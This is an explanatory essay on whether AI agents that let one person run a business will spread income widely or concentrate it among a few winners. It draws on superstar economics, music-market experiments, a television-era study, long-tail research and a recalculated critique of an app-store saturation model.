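# Will AI agents that let one person run a business spread income or concentrate it in a few winners?

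## What is an AI-run solo business, and what would count as spreading income?

A solo business is run by one owner with no employees. Plumbers, translators, consultants and people who sell crafts online have long worked this way. The US Census Bureau classes them as nonemployer businesses, which have receipts but no paid employees. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) cites the Bureau's 2022 count of 29.8 million such businesses, with about $1.7 trillion in combined revenue.

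An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, works out the steps and carries them out with software tools. Someone who wanted to sell software used to need programmers, testers, and people to find customers and answer their questions. A solo owner can now give agents a good part of each of these jobs. An AI-run solo business is one whose owner does this.

Whether these businesses will spread income or concentrate it depends on how many people take part, how many of them earn a living, and what share of the money goes to the top earners. These measures don't necessarily rise or fall together.

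### What agents do for one owner

Agents help most with code. Maor Shlomo, a programmer in Tel Aviv, spent four months building Base44, a platform for vibe coding, which means describing software to an AI model and accepting the code it writes with little or no review. He built Base44 in much the same way. According to Emerging Europe's *Party of one*, AI wrote all of his front-end code (the part of a program that users see) for three months.

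Shlomo then tracked how he spent his hours and built agents to save time. One sorted user feedback and picked out product ideas, another crawled the platform for interface faults, and others wrote and ran tests. Another program monitored the code he released and turned it into daily marketing posts. He shut down his customer-support bot after two weeks because, Nolan writes, reading the tickets himself kept him close to what was happening in the product.

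Dana Snyder's case is more modest and probably closer to what most owners could copy. Snyder, a consultant to nonprofits with no technical background, spent six months using Replit's AI coding tools to build a platform that guides small charities through setting up a monthly giving programme. An agent that uses Snyder's method proposes names for the programme, which used to take hours of consulting time. Another sends messages to speakers before conferences. Snyder is still the only full-time employee.

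The evidence is thinner for bookkeeping and finance. The owners in International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) use agents for jobs ranging from answering sales emails to monitoring finances, though monitoring finances is a smaller job than doing the accounts. J.P. Eggers, a professor of entrepreneurship at New York University, had MBA students try to build startups with agents. He told Nolan that the agents did single tasks well, but that the students had to take much of the output on faith because nobody on the team had deep knowledge of every area.

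### How much of the work agents can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide than successful founders to how often agents do a job properly. It collects 240 real freelance projects, most of them from professionals on Upwork, in fields including product design, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and games. Each project comes with the written brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. Half of the projects took the professional 11.5 hours or less, and half cost $200 or less.

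An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators compare the agent's version with the professional's work and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or about six projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupt or empty files, or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

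The rate then climbed quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the record rose from 4.17% to 15.8%, set by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates the update to July 2026 and gives 16.1%.) Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for a model released in November 2026, lists a score of 41.3% for that model. Most of the increase from 15.8% came with Fable 5.2 alone, since Fable 5.1 had scored 17.9% and the next best model in the page's benchmark table, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%.

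In thirteen months the best agent went from failing nearly every project to passing two in five. Better models account for much of this, but the setup improved too. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. It capped spending at $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, which is significant compared with the median project price of $200.

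The index covers only part of a solo owner's job, the projects an agent can complete alone from a finished brief. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client, teamwork, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's place in search results. The score therefore excludes almost all the work of finding customers and learning what they want.

The owner also has to know which two in five are good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and found that it passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. One of that model's deliverables included an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, but the 3D model was malformed. An owner who can't judge such work can't safely leave the judging to another agent, at least with the models of mid-2026. Even the newest models fall short on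 some ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

### Two predictions

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes the case for wide participation in *The Participation Economy* (2026), a paper addressed to the ministers of the G20 countries. It argues that people who needed software development, market research, design or analysis used to have to join an organisation, hire one, or raise the money to build one. With agents, they can buy this work by the task. A founder can then test a market before hiring, earn revenue before looking for investors, and serve a niche too small for a larger firm. By OpenAI's count, 4 million or more people in the United States have used ChatGPT to help them plan, start or run a business.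 The figure includes people who are only thinking about having a business, so it is at best a measure of interest.

Some of the people who expect this outcome also sell tools meant to bring it about. Henrik Werdelin, who calls AI the next wave of "democratisation" in The Economist's *How Artificial Intelligence could create first solo unicorn*, co-founded Audos, an incubator whose agents help founders in return for a royalty. OpenAI sells AI models too, but it warns in its paper that established firms with better data, distribution and capital could capture most of the gains, and that access to the models will not by itself produce broad benefits.

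Others expect many entrants but few winners. Nolan cites unnamed experts who say the market can sustain only so many successful companies, however many people start one. If one person runs a startup that would have had fifty staff, the wages and shares those staff would have received go to the founder instead. Annabelle Gawer of the University of Surrey told The Economist that the same tools that make a product cheap to build also make it cheap to copy, so a founder without special expertise will find it hard to stay ahead.

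OpenAI's argument is mainly about who can start a business, while the sceptics focus mainly on who ends up with the money.

### The one-person billion-dollar company

The best-known forecast in this area concerns the most extreme kind of success, a one-person company worth a billion dollars. In an interview at a conference in September 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that technology bosses in a group chat had a "betting pool" on the year the first one would appear. He called such a company "unimaginable without AI" and said that it would now happen. *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* (Confino, 2024) brought the remark to a wide audience the following February ("unicorn" is an industry term for a private company worth over $1 billion).

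Nobody had won the bet when Emerging Europe reviewed the candidates in 2026. It named Midjourney, an image service with revenue above $200 million, as the closest so far. Midjourney has fewer than 200 staff, which is very few for that revenue but still far more than one.

Base44 came closer to the spirit of the bet, though not to the sum. Shlomo launched it in February 2025, took nearly $1.5 million from subscriptions within a month, and sold it in June for $80 million to Wix, an Israeli maker of website-building tools. By then it was no longer a solo business. Shlomo had hired his first employee a few weeks earlier, and The Economist counts eight employees at the time of the sale. He had been setting an alarm every two or three hours at night to check that the servers were running, and he told Nolan that he sold because reaching a global market needed consumer marketing skills he lacked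 and Wix had. In March 2026 Wix disclosed that Shlomo could receive up to $90 million more if Base44 met its targets.

Ben Broca had gone further without hiring. Broca's company, Polsia, offers an AI "co-founder" that builds a product from a customer's idea, fixes bugs, answers support requests, runs advertisements and emails the customer a report on the night's work. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 Broca announced revenue running at $4.5 million a year, with Broca as the sole employee. In Indie Hackers' *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months*, Broca puts revenue at nearly $500,000 a month, or almost $6 million a year. The two figures are from about the same time and don't agree, and Fortune's reporter was openly sceptical of AI startups' revenue claims in general.

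The term "sole employee" also needs some care. Broca relies on what he calls a "virtual team", with a law firm in place of an in-house lawyer and an outside company in place of an infrastructure department. Dan Sutera, a startup founder whom Confino interviewed, would put an asterisk beside any billion-dollar founder who got there by using contractors. Contractors matter for the distribution of income because they earn money from the business even though they aren't counted as employees.

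One-person businesses could make millions before today's AI tools. In 2008 the dating site Plenty of Fish made $10 million in profit with one employee, its founder Markus Frind. When he sold it for $575 million in 2015, it had about 75 employees. Founders now seem to be waiting longer to make their first hire. The Economist reports that the median wait rose from under six months in 2022 to over nine in 2024, based on data from Carta, a firm that helps startups manage their shares. But delaying the first hire is different from never hiring, and most of the largest successes did eventually hire.

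### Measuring who gets the money

Few of the figures in these stories are incomes. A billion-dollar valuation is a price for a whole company. Shlomo's $80 million was a one-time sum. Polsia's $4.5 million is revenue, out of which Broca has to pay for the computing that the agents use. Take-home income is what the owner keeps after costs, and in these businesses it can be far below revenue. Eggers told Nolan that AI bills at lean startups can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars a month, close to the cost of the staff that the AI replaces.

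Polsia's customers are a smaller example. They pay $50 a month plus 20% of their revenue, according to Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K*, an interview in which Broca appears as Ben Cera. Before advertising and any other costs, a customer who sells $1,000 a month keeps $750, one who sells $100 keeps $30, and one who sells less than $62.50 loses money. A count of "businesses with revenue" would include all three.

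Averages can also mislead. The mean is the total income divided by the number of owners, and the median is the income of the owner in the middle. A few very large values raise the mean but not the median. The projects in the Remote Labor Index have a mean price of $633 and a median of $200 because a handful cost thousands. Dividing the Census Bureau's $1.7 trillion by its 29.8 million businesses gives a mean of about $57,000, which is a poor guide to a typical owner's income because it is a mean and because it measures revenue before expenses.

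Two further measures describe inequality directly. The top share is the fraction of all earnings that goes to a top group, such as the top 1% or the top 10%. The Gini coefficient summarizes the whole distribution as a number from 0 (all earn the same) to 1 (one earns everything). It is the average income gap between every possible pair of owners, divided by twice the mean income.

Suppose a market has ten owners before agents arrive. One takes home $200,000 a year and nine take home $40,000 each. Afterwards it has a hundred owners, of whom ten take home $300,000, twenty take home $60,000 and seventy take home $5,000. In this example, earning a living means taking home at least $40,000 a year.

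| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Owners taking part | 10 | 100 |
| Owners earning at least $40,000 | 10 | 30 |
| Total take-home income | $560,000 | $4,550,000 |
| Mean | $56,000 | $45,500 |
| Median | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Share of the top tenth | 36% | 66% |
| Share of the single highest earner | 36% | 7% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Both predictions have come true here. Ten times as many people take part and three times as many earn a living, as OpenAI would hope. But the top tenth's share has nearly doubled and the typical owner earns $5,000, as the sceptics would expect. Whether there are "a few winners" also depends on how you measure it, since the top tenth has grown from one person to ten, and no single owner now has close to the 36% that one used to have.

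The fall in the median doesn't mean that anyone became poorer. All ten of the original owners could be among the thirty who earn at least $60,000, with the median falling only because seventy newcomers joined at the bottom. Whether those seventy are better off depends on what they gave up, which the table doesn't show. Earning $5,000 from a business is a gain for someone who keeps their salary but a large loss for someone who gave up a $50,000 job.

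## Why do some markets pay most of the money to a few sellers?

Long before AI agents existed, economists tried to explain why the best-paid singers, comedians and athletes earned hundreds of times as much as colleagues who seemed nearly as good. Sherwin Rosen, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the standard explanation in his 1981 article *The Economics of Superstars*. Economists now use the term "superstar effect" for cases where small differences in quality or luck lead to very large differences in earnings.

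### Rosen's theory

Rosen's explanation has two parts. The first is that buyers don't accept several mediocre products in place of one excellent one. Two slow painters can paint a house as well as one fast painter, but an evening with two mediocre comedians is much less fun than an evening with one good one. The comedian example comes from Felix Koenig's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (American Economic Association, 2023). Buyers will therefore pay extra for the better performer, and most will choose that performer if they can.

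The second part is that one seller can serve many more customers at little extra cost. Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, writes in *It's a winner-take-all market* that Iowa once had more than 1,500 opera houses, and thousands of sopranos made a modest living from singing live. Once recordings arrived, most listeners bought the world's best soprano, because a disc of her cost no more to press than a disc of her understudy. *Winner take-all economics* (2010), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes the same point about writers. J.K. Rowling earned a billion dollars, far more than Homer or Shakespeare, because technology has enlarged the market that one writer can serve.

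Revenue is the price multiplied by the number of customers, and both depend on quality, q:

$$R(q) = p(q) \times n(q)$$

If a 1% improvement in quality lets a seller charge a% more and brings in b% more customers, revenue rises by roughly (a + b)%. Revenue therefore grows faster than quality when a + b is greater than 1. For a recording or an app, b can be very large.

Suppose three invoicing apps compete, and buyers can see how good each one is.

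| App | Quality score | Price per month | Customers | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $12 | 5,000 | $60,000 |
| B | 95 | $11 | 2,500 | $27,500 |
| C | 80 | $8 | 500 | $4,000 |

App A is 5% better than B and earns more than twice as much. It is 25% better than C and earns 15 times as much. Costs can widen the gap. If each customer uses $5 of AI computing a month, A's owner keeps $35,000, about 23 times the $1,500 that C's owner keeps.

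### Why a small lead in quality may not be enough

The table assumes that A can charge more than its rivals without losing customers to them. Lex Borghans and Loek Groot questioned this in 1998. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) simplifies their example to two artists and two listeners. Each listener would pay up to $1 for the weaker artist and up to $2 for the stronger. If neither artist can copy their work, each sells to one listener, so the weaker earns $1 and the stronger earns $2.

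Now suppose that copying is free. The stronger artist sells to both listeners, but she can charge only $1 each, not $2. If she asked $1.50, the weaker artist could take both customers by charging 25 cents, because each would gain 75 cents from buying his work and only 50 cents from buying hers. She earns $2, the same as before, and he earns nothing.

The star earns no more in this example, but her share of the market's income rises from two-thirds to all of it. Listeners gain from the lower price, and the weaker artist loses his income. Adler adds that if several artists share the top level of talent, competition among them leaves the eventual star with no more than she could earn in another job. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, also doubts that small differences in quality must lead to large differences in earnings. For a solo business, a slightly better app may therefore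 earn its owner little if a rival can build a close substitute and sell it for almost nothing.

### Stars who are no better than anyone else

Moshe Adler proposed a different reason for stardom in 1985. He argued that many artists have the talent to be stars, and that those who succeed do so because audiences prefer artists other people also know. People enjoy music more as they learn about it, and they learn partly by talking to friends and reading the press. Both are easier if the artist is already popular. So if chance gives one of several equally good singers a few more fans early on, new listeners have a reason to prefer that singer, and the lead grows.

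Reinforcement means that being popular makes a seller more popular. On the internet it also works through rankings and reviews. It lets a star charge more than an equally good rival, because the rival can't win over the audience even at a lower price. Ackerman (2000), in *New Paths to the Top*, notes that to explain why a market has more than one star, Adler also had to assume that people start to want variety once they have consumed a lot.

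Songs are an obvious case, but practical products can also become more valuable as more people use them. Ackerman's examples are computers, which attract more software when more people own the same kind, and cars, which are easier to get serviced if the make is common. A buyer who has never heard of any of the available apps also has reason to look for a track record. In 1988, Glenn MacDonald built a model of this in which performers who do badly drop out, so audiences will pay more for those with a record of good performances than for beginners.

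Frank and Philip Cook, an economist at Duke University, brought these ideas to a wide public in their 1995 book *The Winner-Take-All Society*. In testimony to Congress, Frank explained that a pieceworker who assembles 101 widgets earns 1% more than one who assembles 100, while in a winner-take-all market a similarly small lead often brings an enormous difference in pay. In *Winner-Take-All Markets*, Frank and Cook (2013) argue that talent is spread much as it always was, but technology now lets people in top positions do more with their talent, which leaves less room for everyone else.

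Frank and Cook also expect such markets to draw in too many people. Each contestant considers their own chance of winning but not how their entry lowers everyone else's, so talented people spend years chasing prizes that somebody would have won anyway. Rosen replied in a 1996 review that people learn their odds quickly and leave when the odds are poor. If he is right, most unsuccessful solo owners are making short, cheap experiments. Ackerman complains that Frank and Cook offer many causes, from falling transport costs to the limited number of names anyone can remember, without explaining how they are related.

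### An experiment on popularity

Rosen's account is hard to tell from Adler's in a real market because nobody can release the same song twice and see whether it succeeds both times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this by building a music website where the same songs could become popular or fail separately in several groups of listeners.

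The researchers chose 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download them for free. One in five saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others each joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world. The choices of the participants who saw no counts showed how appealing each song was on its own.

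Salganik and his co-authors did this twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. The songs appeared in random order in the first experiment, and each world listed them from most to least downloaded in the second. The Gini coefficient for downloads ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the eight worlds of the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second (Salganik and Watts, 2009, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*). It was 0.19 among people in the second experiment who saw no download counts. The songs were the same throughout, so reinforcement more than doubled the inequality in that experiment.

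The ranked list had a strong effect on what people tried. In the second experiment, a visitor had almost a 50% chance of listening to the top song and about a 5% chance of listening to one in the middle. In the first, the chances were about 20% and 7%. Some of the increase may have come from the top song's place on the page, since people click on what is at the top of a list whether or not they care what others like. The second experiment is therefore fairly similar to an app store or a page of search results, which also rank products.

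The counts also made success harder to predict. In Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*, Duncan Watts recalls a song that came first out of 48 in one world and fortieth in another. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

A third run, with 2,930 older and more international participants, produced partly different winners but about the same inequality, which had changed when the display changed. "Life's Mystery", a ballad that had finished in the bottom half in six of the teenagers' eight worlds, came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

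In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts showed participants false counts that reversed the songs' true order of popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered.

Downloads of free songs aren't income, and half of the participants in the original experiments listened to only one song. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and press coverage add to it. But real buyers have more at stake, which may weaken that influence. Someone choosing accounting software has more reason to test it than a teenager choosing a free song.

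### What television did to entertainers

Television made it possible to test Rosen's theory on actual earnings. Before television, a successful entertainer in the United States played to a few hundred people at a time, and afterwards to roughly ten times as many. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2021) uses the fact that the earliest stations had to film live and close to their antennas, so when a city got a station, local entertainers got the larger audience.

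Koenig used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one over the same period. The data cover actors, musicians, dancers, athletes and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets, from the censuses of 1940 to 1970. The government had set the order of station launches by fixed rules, such as population size, so how well a city's entertainers were already doing didn't determine when it got its station.

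The results match Rosen's theory closely. A local station raised the share of entertainers who were in the top 1% of American earners from about 4% to about 8%. The share between the 95th and 99th percentiles grew proportionally half as much, and Koenig can't rule out that it didn't grow at all. The share in every band from the 25th to the 90th percentile shrank, and more entertainers ended up in low-paid work.

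The number of people working as entertainers fell by about 13% in places that could receive a television signal, though the true drop could be anywhere from about 1% to over 20%.

Two historical accidents make the study unusually convincing. In 1948 regulators found a mistake in their model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. Top earnings did not change in cities that had been next in line for a station but didn't get one. Then in 1956 the videotape recorder allowed stations to show programmes filmed elsewhere, and the local stars' advantage disappeared. One of them, Korla Pandit, an organist with his own show on a Los Angeles station, was reportedly teaching piano and playing at mall openings by the 1960s.

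About 60% of the people Koenig traced who later became television stars were already among the top tenth of earners in 1940. Most of them therefore seem to have been successful performers who gained a bigger audience, rather than people with a new kind of talent that television rewarded.

Television extended an entertainer's reach, but it didn't make it easier to become an entertainer, and a station had only so many hours to fill. AI agents mainly reduce the cost of making the product, since solo owners could already reach customers around the world through the internet. So there is no reason to expect a fall in participation like the one Koenig found, and participation may well rise. The effect of newcomers on everyone's earnings depends on how many keep arriving, and under free entry new sellers come in as long as they expect a profit. Koenig's finding that the middle was lost is more likely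 to carry over, because it came from customers moving to the best performers once those performers could serve them all.

### The long tail

The internet also made it possible to sell things that no physical shop would stock. Chris Anderson, then the editor of Wired magazine, argued in a 2004 article and a 2006 book, both called *The Long Tail*, that this would reduce the hits' share of sales. A physical shop has limited shelf space and fills it with products that sell quickly. An online shop can list nearly everything, and its search tools help people find what suits their taste. On a chart of products ranked by sales, the hits form a tall head and everything else forms a long, low tail. Anderson expected the tail's total sales to grow until they rivalled the head's.

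Amazon offered 2.3 million titles when a large bookshop carried between 40,000 and 100,000. In a 2003 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Yu Hu and Michael Smith estimated that access to the extra titles was worth between $731 million and $1.03 billion to readers in 2000, seven to ten times the gain from lower prices online.

Brynjolfsson and Hu, with Duncan Simester, later studied a retailer that sold the same products at the same prices through a catalogue and a website. Sales were less concentrated on the website, even though it offered no wider choice. They linked the difference to customers' use of search and recommendation tools, which makes this the best evidence that easier search moves sales towards niche products.

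Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School disagreed in *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* (2008). She found that on Rhapsody, a music service, the top 1% of titles took 32% of all plays and the top 10% took 78%. Customers who explored the tail were mostly heavy users who also listened to the hits, and people tended to rate obscure titles lower than popular ones. Frank supported Elberse's view in a New York Times column, excerpted in NYU Stern's *In an op-ed, Research Scholar Robert Frank discusses the "winner take all" theory* (2014), with figures from her 2013 book *Blockbusters*. Songs that sold more than a million digital copies made up 7% of sales in 2007 and 15% in 2011, although the tail grew throughout that period.

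Anderson replied to Elberse that percentages mislead when the catalogue keeps growing. In a catalogue of a million songs, the top 1% is 10,000 songs, far more than most people would call hits. This is a fair point about variety, but it doesn't help much with income. Suppose an online shop sells 100,000 obscure books, ten copies of each a year, and passes $2 a copy to the authors. Together the authors receive $2 million a year, but each gets only $20. A long tail can therefore be very good for the shop and its readers even when hardly any seller earns a living from it.

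Heski Bar-Isaac, Guillermo Caruana and Vicente Cuñat showed in *Search, Design, and Market Structure* (2012) that the two sides may both be right. In their model, sellers differ in quality, and each chooses between a broad design that most people find acceptable and a niche design that a few people love. Buyers look at products one at a time until they find one that is good enough, and each look takes some effort.

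When searching gets easier, buyers become choosier. The strongest sellers keep their broad designs and gain customers, because more people keep searching until they find them. Weaker sellers can no longer satisfy these buyers with a broad product, so they switch to niche designs and sell to the people who love them. The strongest sellers and the niche sellers can then both grow, at the expense of ordinary products made for the average customer.

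A niche can be enough for a solo owner. An app with 300 customers who pay $20 a month takes in $72,000 a year. That wouldn't support a team of five, but it could support one owner if costs are low, and agents lower costs.

### Scalable products and capacity-limited services

One seller can take most of a market only if they can serve that much of it. Apps, recorded courses and songs are scalable products, which can reach many more customers at almost no extra cost. Driving, cutting hair and one-on-one teaching are capacity-limited services, where the hours one person can work limit what they can earn.

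If the three apps in the earlier example were tutors with the same quality scores and price ratios, they could charge $60, $55 and $40 an hour. Each could teach 100 hours a month, so if fully booked they would earn $6,000, $5,500 and $4,000. The best tutor would make 1.5 times as much as the weakest, compared with 15 times for the apps. In Rosen's formula, p still rises with quality, but n cannot exceed 100.

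Even the best tutor can teach only so many pupils. As good reviews attract more of them, the tutor can raise the price, as famous surgeons and barristers do, but the pupils left on the waiting list provide work for other tutors. If each tutor teaches 100 hours a month, a town that needs 30,000 hours of tutoring a month needs 300 tutors. A single app can serve 30,000 customers, so a few sellers can take most of the money.

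Agents can turn some capacity-limited services into products that serve any number of customers. Dana Snyder's consulting was limited by capacity, but Snyder's platform can now do part of it for any number of charities. This helps Snyder, but a more famous consultant could do the same, and charities that once had to settle for someone less well known would no longer have to. Recordings hurt Iowa's sopranos in the same way, by letting local listeners choose more famous singers.

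The cap doesn't disappear altogether, though. Some customers pay for the owner's attention, for a visit to their house, or for someone to take responsibility if the work is wrong. One person can do only a limited amount of this, even with agents.

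## What happens to earnings when almost anyone can build a product?

If agents let almost anyone build an app, each new seller leaves a little less for everyone else. In *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026), Armin Catovic, who directs data and AI at the Stockholm company Funnel, models this effect and argues that cheap building tools will bring in many more sellers, lower the average seller's earnings, and make earnings more unequal. The model's equations support the first two conclusions, but they don't show that having more sellers makes earnings more unequal.

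### Sharing a fixed amount of attention

Suppose the customers in a market have a total amount of attention, A, to give to products. B builders compete for it. They also compete with everything a customer might do instead of trying something new, such as keeping the app they already have. Catovic calls this the outside option and gives it a weight of z, meaning that it draws as much attention as z builders would. If all the products are equally good, each builder gets

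$$\frac{A}{B+z}$$

Each unit of attention brings in p dollars, and entering the market costs k. Free entry brings in builders until each one's revenue equals this entry cost:

$$\frac{pA}{B+z} = k \quad\text{so}\quad B = \frac{pA}{k} - z$$

Let A be 10,000, z be 100 and p be 1. With 100 builders, each takes in 50. With 1,000 builders, each takes in about 9. If the entry cost is 1, people enter until there are 9,900 builders, each taking in 1. If AI tools cut the entry cost to 0.1, people enter until there are 99,900 builders, each taking in 0.1. Total revenue rises only from 9,900 to 9,990, so about ten times as many people share less than 1% more money.

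Revenue per builder always ends up equal to the entry cost, k, whatever the total attention, A. If attention doubles to 20,000 while the entry cost stays at 1, there will be 19,900 builders and each will still take in 1. This is Catovic's answer to people who expect AI to expand demand, for example by having agents look for products on their users' behalf. It is correct for the average builder, but the extra demand supports 10,000 more builders, which matters if the question is how many people can make money this way.

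### Adding quality and popularity

Catovic then lets products differ in quality, q, and adds reinforcement, the effect of a product's popularity on new users. β measures how strongly customers respond to quality, and α measures the strength of reinforcement. When α is 0, popularity makes no difference, and when α is 1, a product with twice as many users has twice the pull on new ones.

At each step, a fraction δ of all attention is up for grabs, and each product wins some of it in proportion to its pull, $x^{\alpha}e^{\beta q}$, where x is the attention it already has. Writing Z for the total pull of all the products and the outside option,

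$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-\delta)\,x + \delta A\,\frac{x^{\alpha}e^{\beta q}}{Z}$$

The market comes to rest when $x_{\text{new}}$ equals x. Then δ cancels, which means that the speed at which customers switch doesn't affect where they end up. Collecting the x terms on one side gives

$$x^{1-\alpha} = \frac{A\,e^{\beta q}}{Z} \quad\text{so}\quad x \propto e^{\beta q/(1-\alpha)}$$

Reinforcement therefore magnifies differences in quality. A product whose quality would win it 10% more users than a rival at α = 0 wins 21% more at α = 0.5 and about 160% more at α = 0.9. At α = 1, unless all products are equally good, the best one grows faster than the rest at every step, so its lead never settles.

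If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of attention also follows a bell curve. Attention itself then has what statisticians call a log-normal distribution, with many small values and a few enormous ones. A single number, the log-normal spread s, sets how unequal it is:

$$s = \frac{\beta\sigma}{1-\alpha}$$

Write Φ(t) for the share of a bell curve that lies below t standard deviations from the middle. Then, for a large number of builders,

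$$\text{Share of the top 1\%} = \Phi(s - 2.326)$$

$$\frac{\text{Median}}{\text{Mean}} = e^{-s^2/2}$$

$$\text{Gini coefficient} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) - 1$$

The number 2.326 is used because 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.326 standard deviations above the middle. For the top 10%, it would be 1.282. Raising s from 1 to 2 increases the top 1%'s share of total earnings from 9% to 37% and lowers the median builder's earnings from 61% to 14% of the mean.

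Neither B nor k appears in the formula for s, so in Catovic's own equations cheaper entry cuts every builder's earnings by about the same proportion and leaves the top share unchanged. The top share rises only if AI changes one of the other three quantities, for example by making products differ more in quality or by making customers rely more on rankings.

### The paper's figures don't match its equations

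Catovic tests the model on Apple's App Store, with 800,000 publishers, 38 billion downloads a year, β at 1 and σ at 1.5. Catovic concludes that reinforcement of about 0.6 best matches the reported share of downloads going to the top 1% of publishers, about 70%. But the paper's simulation results are much less unequal than the formulas above imply, even though two of the three formulas appear in its appendix and the third follows from the same distribution.

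| α | s | Top 1% share, Catovic | Top 1% share, recalculated | Gini, Catovic | Gini, recalculated | Median/mean, Catovic | Median/mean, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 9% | 20% | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 2.14 | 31% | 43% | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 3.75 | 69% | 92% | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 7.50 | 89% | nearly 100% | 0.97 | nearly 1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

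The clearest case is α = 0, where popularity plays no part. The market then settles within a few dozen steps, and Catovic ran 300, so stopping the simulation too early can't explain the gap. The paper's code link is an unfilled placeholder, so readers can't trace the cause.

For the top share to be 70%, s must be about 2.85, which means α is about 0.47 if σ is 1.5. With that value of s, the average publisher in the model gets 47,500 downloads, the median publisher gets about 800, and about 23% of publishers get fewer than 100. Catovic cites a real figure of close to a quarter for the share with fewer than 100. That figure counts apps rather than publishers, and the 70% dates from 2016, so the close match may be partly luck.

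Catovic also says that the observed concentration requires reinforcement, but the fit can't establish this because it depends only on s, which is also 2.85 when there is no reinforcement (α = 0) and σ is 2.85. An app store whose products differ enormously in quality would look the same as one whose products differ less and whose customers follow the crowd.

In the music experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, the Gini coefficients correspond to an s of about 0.34 when listeners saw no download counts and between 0.85 and 1.09 when they saw a ranked list. If the formulas apply to 48 free songs, α was between 0.6 and 0.7. This estimate is rough, but it makes near-zero reinforcement hard to believe in a store that ranks its products.

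### The owner's time

Catovic assumes that the entry cost falls towards zero, which makes revenue per builder fall towards zero too. But the entry cost includes the value of the owner's time. Someone who could earn $40 an hour elsewhere and spends 300 hours building an app and finding its first customers has an entry cost of $12,000 before paying for any software. Agents can reduce these hours, but probably more for building than for finding customers.

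Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) build this into a similar model in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*. They assume that new software takes both existing software and human labour, and that neither can fully replace the other. If each accounts for half the cost of new software, tools ten times as good cut that cost to about a third, and tools a hundred times as good cut it to a tenth.

Economists count a builder's time as a cost, so a builder can make zero profit and still earn an income. If the average builder takes in $12,000 for 300 hours of work, has no other costs, and could have earned the same $40 an hour elsewhere, their profit is zero.

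Earnings can fall further where people enjoy the work. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) point out in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that authors write books for revenue and for other gratification. Similarly, someone who enjoys spending their evenings building an app will enter a market that doesn't pay for the hours. If enough people do this, average revenue can fall below what a full-time owner needs.

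### Builders who don't all expect the same

The zero-profit result also depends on every builder having the same prospects. If some start with an advantage, such as an audience or years in a trade, people keep entering until the last to join expects only to break even. Everyone with better prospects than that person can expect a profit, so average profit is above zero. That profit goes to people who already had something others couldn't get from an agent.

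Luck also produces profits. In Koren and colleagues' model, a developer pays to build a project before knowing how good it is, then decides whether to pay a second cost to release it and keep it running. Developers don't release projects that wouldn't cover the second cost. They expect to break even on average, but those with good projects make a lot of money and most of the others lose what they spent.

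Surprisingly, this means that cheaper building can leave both the number of released projects and their average earnings unchanged. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users are worth $3 million in total, releasing a project costs $10,000, and quality varies enough for the average released project to earn three times its release cost. The market then has room for 100 released projects earning $30,000 on average. After release costs, $2 million is left to pay for building. If building costs $5,000, this supports 400 builders, one in four of whom releases a project. If AI cuts the cost of building to $500, it supports 4,000 builders, one in 40 of whom releases a project. There are still 100 projects on the market earning $30,000 on average, though they are better.

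In this model, cheaper building mostly adds attempts that nobody sees, while cheaper release and upkeep add competitors. If the release cost falls to $1,000, there will be 1,000 projects earning $3,000 each. Agents that answer support requests and fix bugs lower the cost of release and upkeep, so the number of competitors should grow, but by less than the number of people building products. The exact cancellation depends on the distribution of quality that Koren and colleagues assume.

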